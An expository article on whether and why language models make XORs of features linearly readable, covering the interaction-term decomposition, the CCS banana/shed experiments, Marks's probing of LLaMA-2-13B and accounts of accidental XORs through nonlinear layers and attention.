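# Linear representation of feature conjunctions and XORs in language models

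## What does it mean for a network to represent XOR linearly?

A large language model processes text as vectors, long lists of numbers that its layers compute from the words. Much of the interpretability research into what these vectors encode relies on the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so that a text about dogs lies further along a "dogs" direction than a text about tax law. The hypothesis doesn't specify how combinations of properties are represented. A difficult case is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. If a model only added up one contribution per property, no linear method could recover the XOR from the total. Yet probing experiments on language models have recovered it, even for pairs of properties with no evident connection. This result affects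 how far researchers can trust their linear tools and how many features they should think a model has.

### Activations, features and probes

Activations are the values that a model's internal units take as it processes a text. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Apart from a normalisation step, layers take input from the stream and add output to it through linear maps, so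 the nonlinear computation happens inside the layers.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, here mostly a yes/no property such as "the text is a question". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and a text with several features is represented by the weighted sum of their directions. The paper illustrates this with a well-known observation about word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

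Researchers train a linear probe on labelled texts to check whether activations carry a feature. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and predicts that the feature is present if the total is positive. If the probe classifies new texts accurately, the feature is linearly readable.

Language has far more properties worth tracking than a residual stream has dimensions. The leading account of how models represent so many is superposition, in which a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as any one text activates few features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features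 linear probes can recover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions when the number of simultaneously active features is fixed.

Sparse autoencoders are second networks meant to undo superposition. They are trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each dictionary entry matches one interpretable feature. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reviews evaluations in which these entries did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

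### Four cases and an interaction term

Take two yes/no features and code each as +1 when it holds and −1 when it does not. Let s stand for "royal" and c for "female". Four words cover the four cases:

| Word | s (royal) | c (female) | sc | Exactly one holds (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | +1 | +1 | +1 | no |
| king | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| woman | −1 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| man | −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

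The product sc equals −1 exactly when the XOR is true. Whatever vectors a network assigns to the four cases, there is one and only one way to write them in the form

h(s, c) = h0 + s·hS + c·hC + sc·hSC.

This assumes nothing about the network. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give the proof: the four functions 1, s, c and sc are mutually orthogonal over the four cases, and four orthogonal functions on four points form a basis. The coefficients are signed averages. The vector h0 is the plain mean, hS is the mean after flipping the sign of the two non-royal vectors, and the last coefficient is

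hSC = ¼ · [h(queen) + h(man) − h(king) − h(woman)].

The interaction term hSC is the part of the activations that depends on the two features jointly. Moving from commoner to royal changes the vector by 2hS + 2hSC among women and by 2hS − 2hSC among men, so the "royal" direction differs between the sexes unless hSC is zero. In an additive encoding, each feature contributes the same vector whatever the other feature's value, so hSC = 0 and the four points form a parallelogram. Rearranging hSC = 0 gives the king-and-queen arithmetic.

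No linear probe can read the XOR from an additive encoding. Because the encoding is additive and the probe's score is linear, score(king) + score(woman) must equal score(queen) + score(man). To read the XOR, the probe would have to give king and woman positive scores and queen and man negative scores, so the two sums could not be equal.

A probe that fails in this way still does better than chance. A probe that computes OR classifies three of the four words correctly, so if the four cases are equally common, an additive encoding already allows 75% accuracy on the XOR. Only accuracy above 75% is evidence of an interaction term. Superposition does not change the argument. If the directions for "royal" and "female" overlap, a probe for one also responds to the other, but the other feature shifts the probe's output by the same amount whether or not the first is present, so the four words still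 form a parallelogram.

XOR is nearly alone in being out of reach. There are 16 Boolean functions of two variables, one for each way of labelling the four cases yes or no. If both features are readable from an additive encoding, so are 14 of the 16: the two constants, the two features and their negations, the four functions that pick out a single case, and the four that leave a single case out. Only XOR and its negation are missing. (With more features the readable share shrinks fast, to 104 of 256 functions for three and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.)

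All 16 functions become readable once hS, hC and hSC are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the other two. The four points are then the corners of a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can separate any subset of those corners from the rest. If the interaction term hSC is nonzero but lies in the plane that hS and hC span, the four points stay in a plane, and at most 14 functions are readable. A large enough hSC within that plane can make the XOR readable, but then some other function becomes unreadable. This is a special case in a space of thousands of dimensions, where hSC will have a part outside the plane unless something in particular keeps it there. That part separates the two sides of the XOR by twice its length, so if texts scatter little in that direction, a probe can succeed even when hSC is much smaller than hS or hC. The XOR is then readable but has low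 salience, meaning that activations vary little along its direction.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares two codes for coloured shapes. In the first, each pair of colour and shape has its own neuron. A later unit can then respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, which is an XOR-type choice. In the second, colours and shapes have separate neurons, and no linear unit can make that choice. With two colours and two shapes, applying the decomposition to the first code gives hS, hC and hSC equal lengths, so the interaction is as prominent as colour or shape.

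Whether an encoding is additive also depends on which features one counts, a point that Elhage and colleagues make about linear representations in general. If the product sc counts as a third feature, the four-term formula becomes a sum with one contribution per feature. A readable XOR is therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, as long as there are relevant features besides s and c. An additional feature could be the XOR itself, the AND, or some other property that happens to accompany one combination in the data. With real texts, h(s, c) is an average over many examples, so if royal women in a dataset appear mostly in stories about coronations, a "coronation" feature will contribute to hSC. The more general question of how networks combine feature vectors into more complicated relationships was still open when *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) surveyed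 the proposed mechanisms.

### Weak and strong AND

A natural objection to the impossibility proof is that XOR is "OR but not AND", so if a probe can read OR and can read AND from an additive encoding, it should also be able to read XOR by subtracting AND from OR.

We can recode the features as a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The sum a + b is then 0 when neither is true, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 when both are. A threshold of 0.5 turns this sum into OR, and a threshold of 1.5 turns it into AND. The two probes use the same direction and differ only in the threshold, so their scores always differ by the same constant. This is the weak sense of representing AND, which requires no extra computation or direction.

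In the strong sense, AND has its own direction, a vector v that is present in the activations when features a and b both hold and absent otherwise. A linear step cannot create this term from a and b. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a single neuron can, using the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both features hold and 0 in the other three cases. XOR is then a + b − 2·AND, which is 1 when exactly one feature holds and 0 otherwise.

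The ±1 coding shows why this had to happen. In that coding, AND equals ¼(1 + s + c + sc), so a direction v for AND adds v/4 to the interaction term. Only six of the 16 Boolean functions have no sc part: the constants, the two features and their negations. If a network gives any of the other ten a direction outside the plane of the two feature directions, a probe can read the XOR too, even if the network never computed it as such.

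Definitions from Hänni and colleagues quantify the gap between the two senses. They call a feature weakly linearly represented if a hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it. Their stricter notion requires a linear read-off within some error ε of the true value, 0 or 1, on every input. An additive encoding can meet the weak definition for AND, but it cannot meet the strict one with ε below ¼. The read-off values have the same sum on both diagonals of the parallelogram, while the true values of AND sum to 1 on one diagonal and 0 on the other. The four errors must make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is ¼ or larger. For XOR the difference is 2, so at least one error is ½ or larger, and a read-off that always returns ½ does equally well in the worst case.

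Even weak AND does not follow automatically from having two linearly represented features. The argument that it does treats each combination of feature values as a single point, but real activations vary within each combination. Suppose the activations consist of two independent numbers, x1 and x2, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first feature holds when x1 exceeds 0.5, and the second when x2 does. A linear probe can classify either feature perfectly. Their AND holds in the top right quarter of the square, and no straight line can separate that quarter from the rest. The best line, x1 + x2 = 4/3, misclassifies one case in twelve.

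The free AND relies on four tight clusters with clear gaps between them, but examples lie right up to the boundary of each feature. AND also needs tighter clusters than the features themselves do. With orthogonal feature directions of equal length, the boundary for AND is only about 0.71 times as far from the nearest cluster centres as the boundary for a single feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that when the two sides of each feature come arbitrarily close together, the AND may be unreadable even after a further nonlinear layer has processed the activations. So the claim that the AND of two readable features is also readable is an empirical one about how activations cluster, and it does not follow from the definition of a probe.

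### Readable and used

Some writers on XORs say that a model "linearly represents" a feature when they mean only that a linear probe can extract it. This is a loose use of the term, since many researchers reserve it for directions that the model itself uses. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, so later layers could use an XOR that a probe reads cleanly with little computation, though they don't necessarily do so.

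A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. In the code with one neuron per coloured shape, a probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the neurons for all the red shapes, though Olah sees no good reason to say that the code has a "red" feature. A probe can also detect a different property that coincides with the intended one throughout the dataset, or it can memorise the labels. To guard against memorising, researchers use control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label, so a probe's accuracy on them can't come from the concept under study.

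Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, subtract the control score from the real one for this reason, and they still warn that a model may not rely on a decodable feature when it predicts. They followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, through 19 training checkpoints of two small Pythia models. At each checkpoint they trained probes and measured how strongly the gradient of the prediction loss concentrated on the directions the probes found. Probe performance usually rose throughout training, while the gradient measure often peaked early and fell, then rose again later for some concepts. The gradient measure tracks how sensitive the loss is to small changes along a direction, which is not quite the same as whether the model uses that direction, but the results show that decodability and relevance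 to the training objective can diverge.

In a more direct test, Elazar and colleagues located a feature's direction with a probe, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. For an XOR, the equivalent would be to delete hSC but keep hS and hC, since removing either feature's own direction would disturb far more than the combination.

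## What did probing experiments on language models find?

The first evidence that XORs can be read from a language model's activations came from a debate about how to find out what a model knows without supplying the answers. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a "truth" direction in the activations without labelled examples. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and concluded that it finds whichever feature is most prominent. The results of one of their experiments made sense only if the activations contained an XOR that had no apparent use.

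### Contrast pairs and bananas

CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The model processes both, and the researchers record the activations. They subtract the average of all the Yes texts from each Yes text, do the same for the No texts, and rescale each group by its standard deviation. This normalisation should stop a probe from simply detecting the last word. They then train a linear probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to minimise the sum over all pairs of

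[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs ½ for everything. The predicted answer to a question is yes if the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) is above ½.

The feature that CCS is meant to find is itself an XOR. A text like "Are cats mammals? No" gives the right answer when either the true answer is yes or the text ends in "No", but not both. If both hold, the text denies something true, and if neither holds, it affirms something false. It is not very surprising for a language model to represent this XOR, because whether an answer is right helps predict what comes next.

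Farquhar and colleagues ran their main tests on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using activations from layer 30 of 80. Each prompt contained a film review followed by a claim that its sentiment was positive or negative, and these two claims served as Yes and No. CCS identified the sentiment well on the plain prompts. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a pair. They trained 50 probes from different random starting points. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly distinguished the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

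Two simpler methods also ended up sorting the prompts by banana and shed: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and k-means, which divides data into clusters.

### The exchange between Shah and Marks

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned the CCS result in the discussion below an online summary by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. Both texts of a pair end in the same distractor word, so a probe that detects "banana" gives both the same output, and CCS penalises exactly that. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probes had learned a different function, the XOR of "ends in banana" and "is the negative text of the pair":

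| Pair | Text | Output of a banana probe | Output of the XOR probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | x+ | 1 | 1 |
| banana | x− | 1 | 0 |
| shed | x+ | 0 | 0 |
| shed | x− | 0 | 1 |

The banana probe has a loss of 2 on each banana pair and 1 on each shed pair. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of only 0.2, and the XOR probe has a loss of zero. Averaging the XOR probe's p(x+) and 1 − p(x−) gives 1 for every banana pair and 0 for every shed pair, so the final classifier detects bananas even though the XOR probe alone does not. Farquhar and colleagues had proved that the same construction works for any yes/no feature of the questions. Their theorem shows that such a function exists, but does not show that a linear probe can compute it from a real model's activations.

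Marks had expected the normalisation to rule this out, because it removes what a linear probe could use to tell positive texts from negative ones. Shah answered that it removes that feature's own direction but leaves the XOR's direction in place. The four-term formula shows why. Let s be +1 for banana and −1 for shed, and let c be +1 for x+ and −1 for x−. Subtracting each group's mean removes h0 and c·hC, leaving s·hS + sc·hSC. The two texts of a pair share the first term, so a probe can give them opposite outputs only through the interaction term, sc·hSC. Shah also noted that further normalisation would not have helped, because the sentiment signal that CCS is supposed to find is also an interaction with the ending, and removing all such interactions would remove it too.

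The PCA result, which puzzled Marks less, is also evidence of an interaction term. The team applied PCA to the difference between the two normalised vectors of each pair. In that difference, s·hS cancels and 2s·hSC remains, apart from small effects of the rescaling, so PCA could separate banana from shed only because of the interaction term. PCA separated the examples by banana versus shed rather than by sentiment, so in these activations the interaction between a random word and the ending was larger than the interaction that encodes whether the claim about the review is correct.

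Another experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict that opinion. The XOR here is whether the claim about the review agrees with Alice. A model might well track this agreement, especially as the prompt describes Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, whereas the XOR of "banana" and "negative" has a less obvious use.

Shah suggested that models might represent such combinations because they are useful in general. With one direction each for a, b and their XOR, later layers can read any Boolean function of a and b linearly. He did not claim that this always holds, and he thought a model might sometimes leave out the XOR direction to save a dimension. He thought computing XORs might be especially useful where a statement is followed by Yes or No, but said it was speculation that this would recur in other contexts. He also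 said that the team had seen the XOR direction in PCA plots that the paper did not include. Such plots need a clean distractor, he said, because otherwise other differences between the texts dominate.

Marks thought the general version of the claim would be shocking, partly because it seemed to imply that ordinary probes should fail on new kinds of data, which they often don't. He called this version "representation of arbitrary XORs" (RAX). In its strongest form, RAX holds that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even when there is no reason for it to do so. This is a much stronger claim than Shah had made. Marks set out to refute RAX, but in January 2024 he reported that the experiments supported Shah.

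### Probes on statements about cities

Marks distrusted the prompts used in the CCS work, so he used simpler statements that he and Max Tegmark had compiled for an earlier study of truth in language models. The data consisted of about 1,500 true and false statements that a city is in a particular country, plus the negation of each. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text then had three yes/no features: has_alice (it starts with "Alice:"), has_not (it contains "not") and label (the statement is true). For example, "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." has the first two features but not the third.

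Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. He recorded the residual stream at layer 14 over the last token, which was always a full stop. He had used the same position in the earlier study, so he had not searched for a layer that favoured XORs. He trained logistic regression probes on 80% of each file and tested them on the rest.

The three possible pairs of features are not equally informative about RAX:

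| XOR | When it is true | Does it mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| has_not XOR label | the city really is in the country named | yes, it is the underlying fact |
| has_alice XOR has_not | Alice without "not", or Bob with it | nothing evident |
| has_alice XOR label | Alice with a false statement, or Bob with a true one | nothing evident |

The first XOR is a weak test because representing whether Turin is in Italy is obviously useful to a model. Marks relied most on has_alice XOR has_not, which combines two arbitrary properties of the wording.

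Marks found probes that classified the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he examined. The four combinations of has_alice and has_not are equally common in his data, so a probe for their OR would classify the XOR with 75% accuracy, which is the relevant baseline. With about 600 test statements, the standard error around 75% is less than two percentage points, so accuracy near 100% is far beyond sampling error.

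In a second, stricter version of the experiment, Marks subtracted the mean of the negated statements from each negated statement and did the same for the unnegated ones, much as CCS does with its pairs. A linear probe could then no longer detect has_not, but probes could still detect has_alice XOR has_not and has_not XOR label with good accuracy. For has_alice XOR has_not, centring also removes the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach on an additive encoding. In such an encoding, it would move the "Alice with not" cluster on top of "Alice without not", and likewise for Bob. Each merged cluster would contain as many texts with the XOR as without it, and if the spread within clusters didn't depend on "not", no classifier could beat 50%. Good accuracy after centring therefore has to come from something that the two features produce jointly.

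PCA plots suggested that the joint part was small, so the XOR had low salience even though a probe could read it easily. The feature has_not lay along the first principal component and has_alice along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. Marks plotted components 7 to 10, coloured by the XOR, to make it visible, but one reader remarked that the two classes still looked mixed there. The probe could use all 5,120 dimensions, and full separation probably draws on many directions that each contribute little.

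Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) later found the same combination in small networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, they generated data from two hidden variables and compared a trained network with a random one. When the networks had enough units, a linear readout recovered the variables almost perfectly from both. But the two variables accounted for about 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and only about 20% in the random network. The paper covers simulated data and vision models, not language models.

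Marks also tried a version with the name at the end of the statement, and read the activations over the name itself. In another version, the input was a passage generated by a LLaMA model, followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". This version most closely resembles the DeepMind prompts. He later called its XOR, has_true XOR has_banana, a stronger example of a useless XOR, because a model might have some use for combining other features with "not". The probes again reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

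### A small dataset in a large space

The probes had about 2,400 training examples and 5,120 weights to fit. A linear classifier with more dimensions than examples can nearly always fit any labelling of its training data, even random labels, so only the score on the test statements is informative. The split between training and test statements caused a problem with those scores, which readers noticed after Marks published the results of a control. He had run the same probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and some scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

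This can happen because the files were balanced before Marks split them. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If chance puts all five true ones and three of the false ones into the training set, the probe may learn that "India" goes with truth. The two statements left for testing are both false, so the probe would get both wrong. The test set tends to contain the reverse of any accidental pattern in the training set. Marks agreed that his training and test sets were not independent and thought this was enough to explain the low scores.

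The same flaw cannot easily explain the high scores. A statement and its negation share a city, a country and a prefix, and differ only in "not", so they have opposite values of has_alice XOR has_not. A probe that had memorised the value for "Alice, Turin, Italy" from one statement would get the other wrong, so leakage would lower the accuracy on this XOR, which matters most. Leakage could raise the accuracy on has_not XOR label, which has the same value for both statements, but that accuracy matters less because this is the XOR with a natural meaning.

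Marks reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs to check that the scores far below 50% came from the small dataset. Each input consisted of generated text, then either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", and then "banana" or "shed". The features were has_true, has_banana and label (whether the token after the generated text was the most likely one). He ran the probes on both the trained model and the shuffled copy.

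The rerun is a weaker test of RAX than its size suggests. Marks was surprised at how poorly the probe read has_true, and attributed this to reading the activations one token after the word. If a probe can barely read a feature, failing to read its XORs is only weak evidence against RAX, because RAX applies only to pairs of features that are both linearly readable. Marks saw the rerun mainly as a sanity check. He thought a proper follow-up would need features that a probe can clearly read and that depend on more than the presence of a single word.

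### Weaker results and later evidence

One reader tested such a feature using an internal model and a sample of 100,000 Amazon product reviews. He put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each review, as Marks had done, and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the two individual features reached more than 90% accuracy, while accuracy for the XOR varied by layer and was at most 75%. He described these results as preliminary and had low confidence in them.

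An OR probe scores 75% on the XOR if it can read both features perfectly, but the baseline is lower if it can't. If a probe reads the name perfectly and sentiment with 90% accuracy, the best it can typically do under an additive encoding is follow sentiment for reviews with one name, where it gets 90% right, and give a constant answer for the others, where it gets 50% right, for an average of 70%. A score of 75% could therefore reflect a small interaction term, or none if the sentiment probe was nearly perfect. Either way, it is far below the near-perfect separation of the city statements.

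Differences between the texts may account for much of the gap. Marks's statements all followed one short template and ended in the same token, so activations probably varied little within each of the four cases. Product reviews differ in length, subject and style, and the resulting variation in activations can hide a direction of low salience while leaving more prominent features readable. Another reader raised this possibility and asked for experiments on longer and more varied passages. The features also differ, since "Alice" and "not" are single words, while sentiment is spread over a whole review. That difference can't be the full explanation, because Marks also treated has_alice XOR label as a readable combination, and a statement's truth isn't contained in a single word either.

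Probes found little evidence of readable XORs in small models. A follow-up code project, *geometry of truth*, extended Marks's software to other models and to the Pythia family's training checkpoints to test whether RAX emerges during training. In the discussion of Marks's results, a reader reported that probes on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer at training step 16,000. If the XOR were a stable part of how this model encodes text, one would expect it to persist at later checkpoints. A single success among many combinations of layer and checkpoint could also be due to chance.

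Marks's near-perfect results came from one model, mostly at one layer, with short or artificial texts. Later work has sometimes described the finding more broadly than these experiments justify. For example, *Compressed Computation* (2025), which proposes a mechanism for the finding, credits Marks with observing that XOR directions commonly occur in models. No one appears to have published a rerun of his probes on a language model from 2025 or 2026.

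The closest recent evidence comes from linguistics. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's vector for "walk" used as a verb is the sum of a "walk" part and a "verb" part. They averaged the vectors for each word in each grammatical class and split every average into an overall mean, a word part, a class part and a remainder specific to the combination. With two words and two classes, this decomposition is the four-term formula, and the remainder is its interaction term. To avoid mistaking sampling noise for an interaction, they estimated each part separately on two halves of the data and measured how closely the estimates agreed.

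The interaction was present in all six pretrained transformers examined, so additivity fails in models other than LLaMA-2-13B. The interaction, and with it the departure from additivity, grew from layer to layer. The interaction term hSC also overlapped with the directions for word and class, which were nearly orthogonal to each other. Part of hSC therefore lay in the space of these basic features rather than in a separate direction.

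These measurements are averages, so they can show a real interaction that is too small to classify individual texts by. Also, "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb differ in meaning and in the words that follow them, so it is useful for a model to represent that combination of word and part of speech separately. The same reason doesn't apply to the combination of "Alice" and "not".

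## Can ordinary nonlinear layers make XORs readable by accident?

A model that has no use for the combination of "Alice" and "not" could still encode it as a by-product of other computation. Shah calls this an incidental explanation. In a utility explanation, training favours XORs because they help the model predict text. Incidental explanations are easy to motivate, because only a purely additive encoding hides an XOR completely, and transformer layers are nonlinear. It is harder to explain why an accidental interaction term would be large enough, relative to the scatter of the activations, for a probe to classify nearly every text correctly.

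### The XOR in a single neuron

Suppose a neuron adds two features, s and c, each equal to +1 or −1, and applies ReLU. It outputs 2 when both features hold and 0 in the other three cases, so

ReLU(s + c) = ½ + s/2 + c/2 + sc/2.

The product sc, which represents the XOR, has the same coefficient as either input. If the weights are unequal, its coefficient equals that of the input with the smaller weight. This follows from the fact that ReLU(z) is z/2 plus |z|/2. If z = w1·s + w2·c, the first term gives the two features coefficients of w1/2 and w2/2. The second term depends only on whether s and c agree, and it produces an sc term whose coefficient is half the smaller weight.

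The sc term comes from the bend in ReLU at zero. With a large positive bias, the total stays above zero in all four cases, so the neuron is linear. With a large negative bias, the neuron is always off. Neither bias produces an sc term. Real neurons have thousands of inputs, and the inputs other than s and c act like a bias that changes from text to text. In most texts, s and c are too weak to push the neuron across the bend.

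Suppose there are d independent inputs with equal weights w. Averaged over the other inputs, the coefficient of the single feature s is about w/2, and the coefficient of the XOR term sc is about w² times the probability density of the total at the bend. The total has a standard deviation of w√d, so the XOR's coefficient is about 0.8/√d times the single feature's, or 8% of it for 100 inputs. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) gives the same scaling for neurons with random weights, with the expected squared coefficient falling as 1/d for a single feature and as 1/d² for an XOR of two.

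The residual stream reduces the XOR's share further, because each layer adds its output to its input. The input at first contains s and c but no sc, so this addition strengthens only the basic features. Suppose the stream carries s and c along two perpendicular directions, each with length 1, and the neuron above writes its output along a third. The vector for s then has length 1 in its own direction and ½ in the neuron's, about 1.12 in total, while the vector for sc has length ½. The XOR was as strong as s in the neuron, but in the stream its vector is less than half as long as the one for s. A probe can still read the XOR by using the other two directions to subtract s and c from the neuron's output.

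LLaMA-2's units, unlike plain ReLU neurons, multiply two weighted sums of their inputs after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. A product of two sums contains sc terms directly, so some interaction between any two features is almost unavoidable in such a model.

### Random layers and redundant features

In the discussion of Marks's results, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tested whether random nonlinear layers are enough to make XORs readable. He generated vectors of +1s and −1s, treating each entry as a separate feature, and passed them through ten random ReLU networks with skip connections like those of a transformer. The XORs did not become readable. Roger then built each input by joining many copies of a shorter vector, so that every feature appeared in many entries. When this redundancy was very high, probes could read the XORs, even though the networks were untrained.

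A counting argument shows why the copies matter. Independent features and all the XORs among them are mutually orthogonal, like s, c and sc, while the linear read-offs from d numbers span only d dimensions (leaving constants aside). The shares of each function's variance that the best linear read-offs explain can therefore add up to at most d. If d features are all perfectly readable, nothing is left for their XORs. If the d entries hold only k distinct features, d − k is left for combinations. A stream with 5,120 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2-13B's, could in principle allow exact read-offs of 100 such features and all their pairwise XORs, but not of 101 features and all of theirs.

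Random neurons have a similar limit. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved that a linear read-off from random neurons can effectively fit only linear functions of d inputs until the number of neurons exceeds roughly d². Above that threshold, it can also fit products of two inputs. With unlimited neurons, the number of training examples has to pass the same threshold. Marks's probes on the city statements had about 2,400 examples, so very roughly, ignoring constant factors, they could pick up accidental XORs if fewer than about 50 properties varied independently. That is conceivable for statements that all follow one template, but much less so for product reviews.

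In simulations of brain circuits, *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks* found that random connections can make neurons selective for combinations of three to four inputs when the nonlinearities are strong and the inputs are redundant.

Roger's experiment shows that XORs can become readable by accident, but he used artificial networks and chose how redundant their features were. He thought features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not enough for this to work. Even if a model encodes "Alice" in a single direction, a later layer can spread it over many neurons. Whether the XOR of "Alice" and "not" becomes readable then depends on how many of those neurons also respond to "not".

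### Marks's shuffled model

Marks had considered the same possibility and tested it on LLaMA-2-13B itself. In a copy of the model, he shuffled the weights of every parameter along its last dimension. He preferred this to drawing new random weights because it destroys what the model learned but keeps basic statistics of the weights. If passing through many nonlinear layers is enough to mix features, the XORs should be readable in the shuffled copy too.

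| Feature | Trained model | Shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|
| has_alice and has_not | readable | readable |
| has_alice XOR has_not | near-perfect accuracy | no better than the 75% baseline |
| label (the statement is true) | readable | not readable |

The name and the "not" stay readable because a shuffled model still assigns the same vector to a word such as "Alice" every time it appears. But telling whether Turin is in Italy requires knowledge that the shuffling erased. Marks concluded from the middle row that chance alone does not explain the XORs.

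Untrained networks are a useful control because they can resemble trained ones in unexpected ways. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common automated scores for sparse autoencoders fail to separate the two. In a related test, word vectors looked more like a superposition of sparse features after passing through a random two-layer network. The XOR's disappearance when Marks shuffled the weights is therefore informative.

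However, the low score in the shuffled copy could be partly an artefact, because the dependence between Marks's training and test sets lowers the accuracy on has_alice XOR has_not. His rerun with 10,000 inputs reduced the problem, but he regarded it mainly as a sanity check.

Readers also doubted that the comparison was fair. One objected that a scrambled network won't build the general-purpose representations of a trained one, so its failure is weak evidence about how trained networks come to represent XORs. A more specific worry is that the scrambled network may not represent the basic features well enough. The name comes at the start of the statement, and Marks probed the full stop at the end, so attention has to move the information there. A trained model can do this through many heads and re-encode the result in later layers, but in a scrambled one, attention mixes the name with the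 other words in arbitrary proportions.

Marks had checked that has_alice and has_not were still readable, which answers the simplest form of this objection. But a readable feature can still be weak. In a neuron with many inputs, the coefficient of sc is proportional to the product of the two features' weights. If shuffling halves the strength of both features relative to everything else in the activations, it cuts their interaction term to a quarter. The features could then remain readable while their XOR becomes too weak to distinguish from the scatter.

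The shuffled copy is therefore good evidence that a stack of nonlinear layers of this size does not make XORs readable by itself. It is much weaker evidence that XORs don't become readable by accident in trained models, where training has made the features strong and involved many components in computing them.

### Interference between features

In reply to Marks, the interpretability researcher Hoagy Cunningham proposed a way that XORs could become readable by accident. In his account, the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, because the two computations share components. If the "Alice" vector changes consistently when the sentence contains "not", a probe can use that change to read the XOR, even though the model never computes the XOR as a separate quantity.

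Attention can make XORs readable by accident. An attention head moves information between tokens, and its weights on earlier tokens must add up to 1. Suppose that, at the final full stop, a head assigns a raw weight of 2 to the name, 4 to the rest of the statement, and 2 to "not" if the word occurs. Dividing by the total gives the name a third of the attention without "not" and a quarter with it. The difference between "Alice" and "Bob" is therefore a quarter smaller in the head's output for negated statements. This creates an interaction term one-seventh as long as the head's average contribution to the has_alice direction.

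One head of this kind isn't enough. Its interaction term points along the has_alice direction, so the four cases form a trapezoid, and no flat cut can separate one diagonal pair from the other. If a second head always gives a third of its attention to the name and writes an equally strong signal at a right angle to the first head's, the ratio between the two signals changes when "not" is present. This tilts the has_alice direction and gives the interaction term a component outside the plane of the two features, about 7% as long as the has_alice vector. Cunningham's example involves many heads with partly shared functions, and some variety among them is enough to make the XOR linearly readable.

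Two features can also interfere with each other when they share a neuron. If one has already moved the neuron's input past the bend in its activation function, the neuron responds differently to the other. Cunningham expects such dependence to be common, because a model that allows some interference can fit more computation into the same number of layers.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes how superposition creates such links between unrelated features. When two layers both hold more features than dimensions, the connections between their features have to share the same weights. Some features then affect others in ways that don't help the model and may raise its loss. Olah and colleagues trained pairs of small models from different random starting points and found that the useful connections recurred in both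 models, while the unwanted ones were independent. An unwanted connection is linear, so it doesn't create an sc term by itself, but it can move a neuron's input towards or across the bend in its activation function.

Cunningham's account predicts that the two versions of a feature will be similar, so the XOR should have small margins, with texts close to the probe's decision boundary. It also predicts low salience, which fits Marks's PCA plots. Cunningham did not treat this as strong support, because an XOR that did not arise by accident would probably be less salient than the basic features too. *Compressed Computation*, for instance, finds that a small network that computes many ANDs also makes XORs readable, but that reading them takes much larger weights than reading a single feature.

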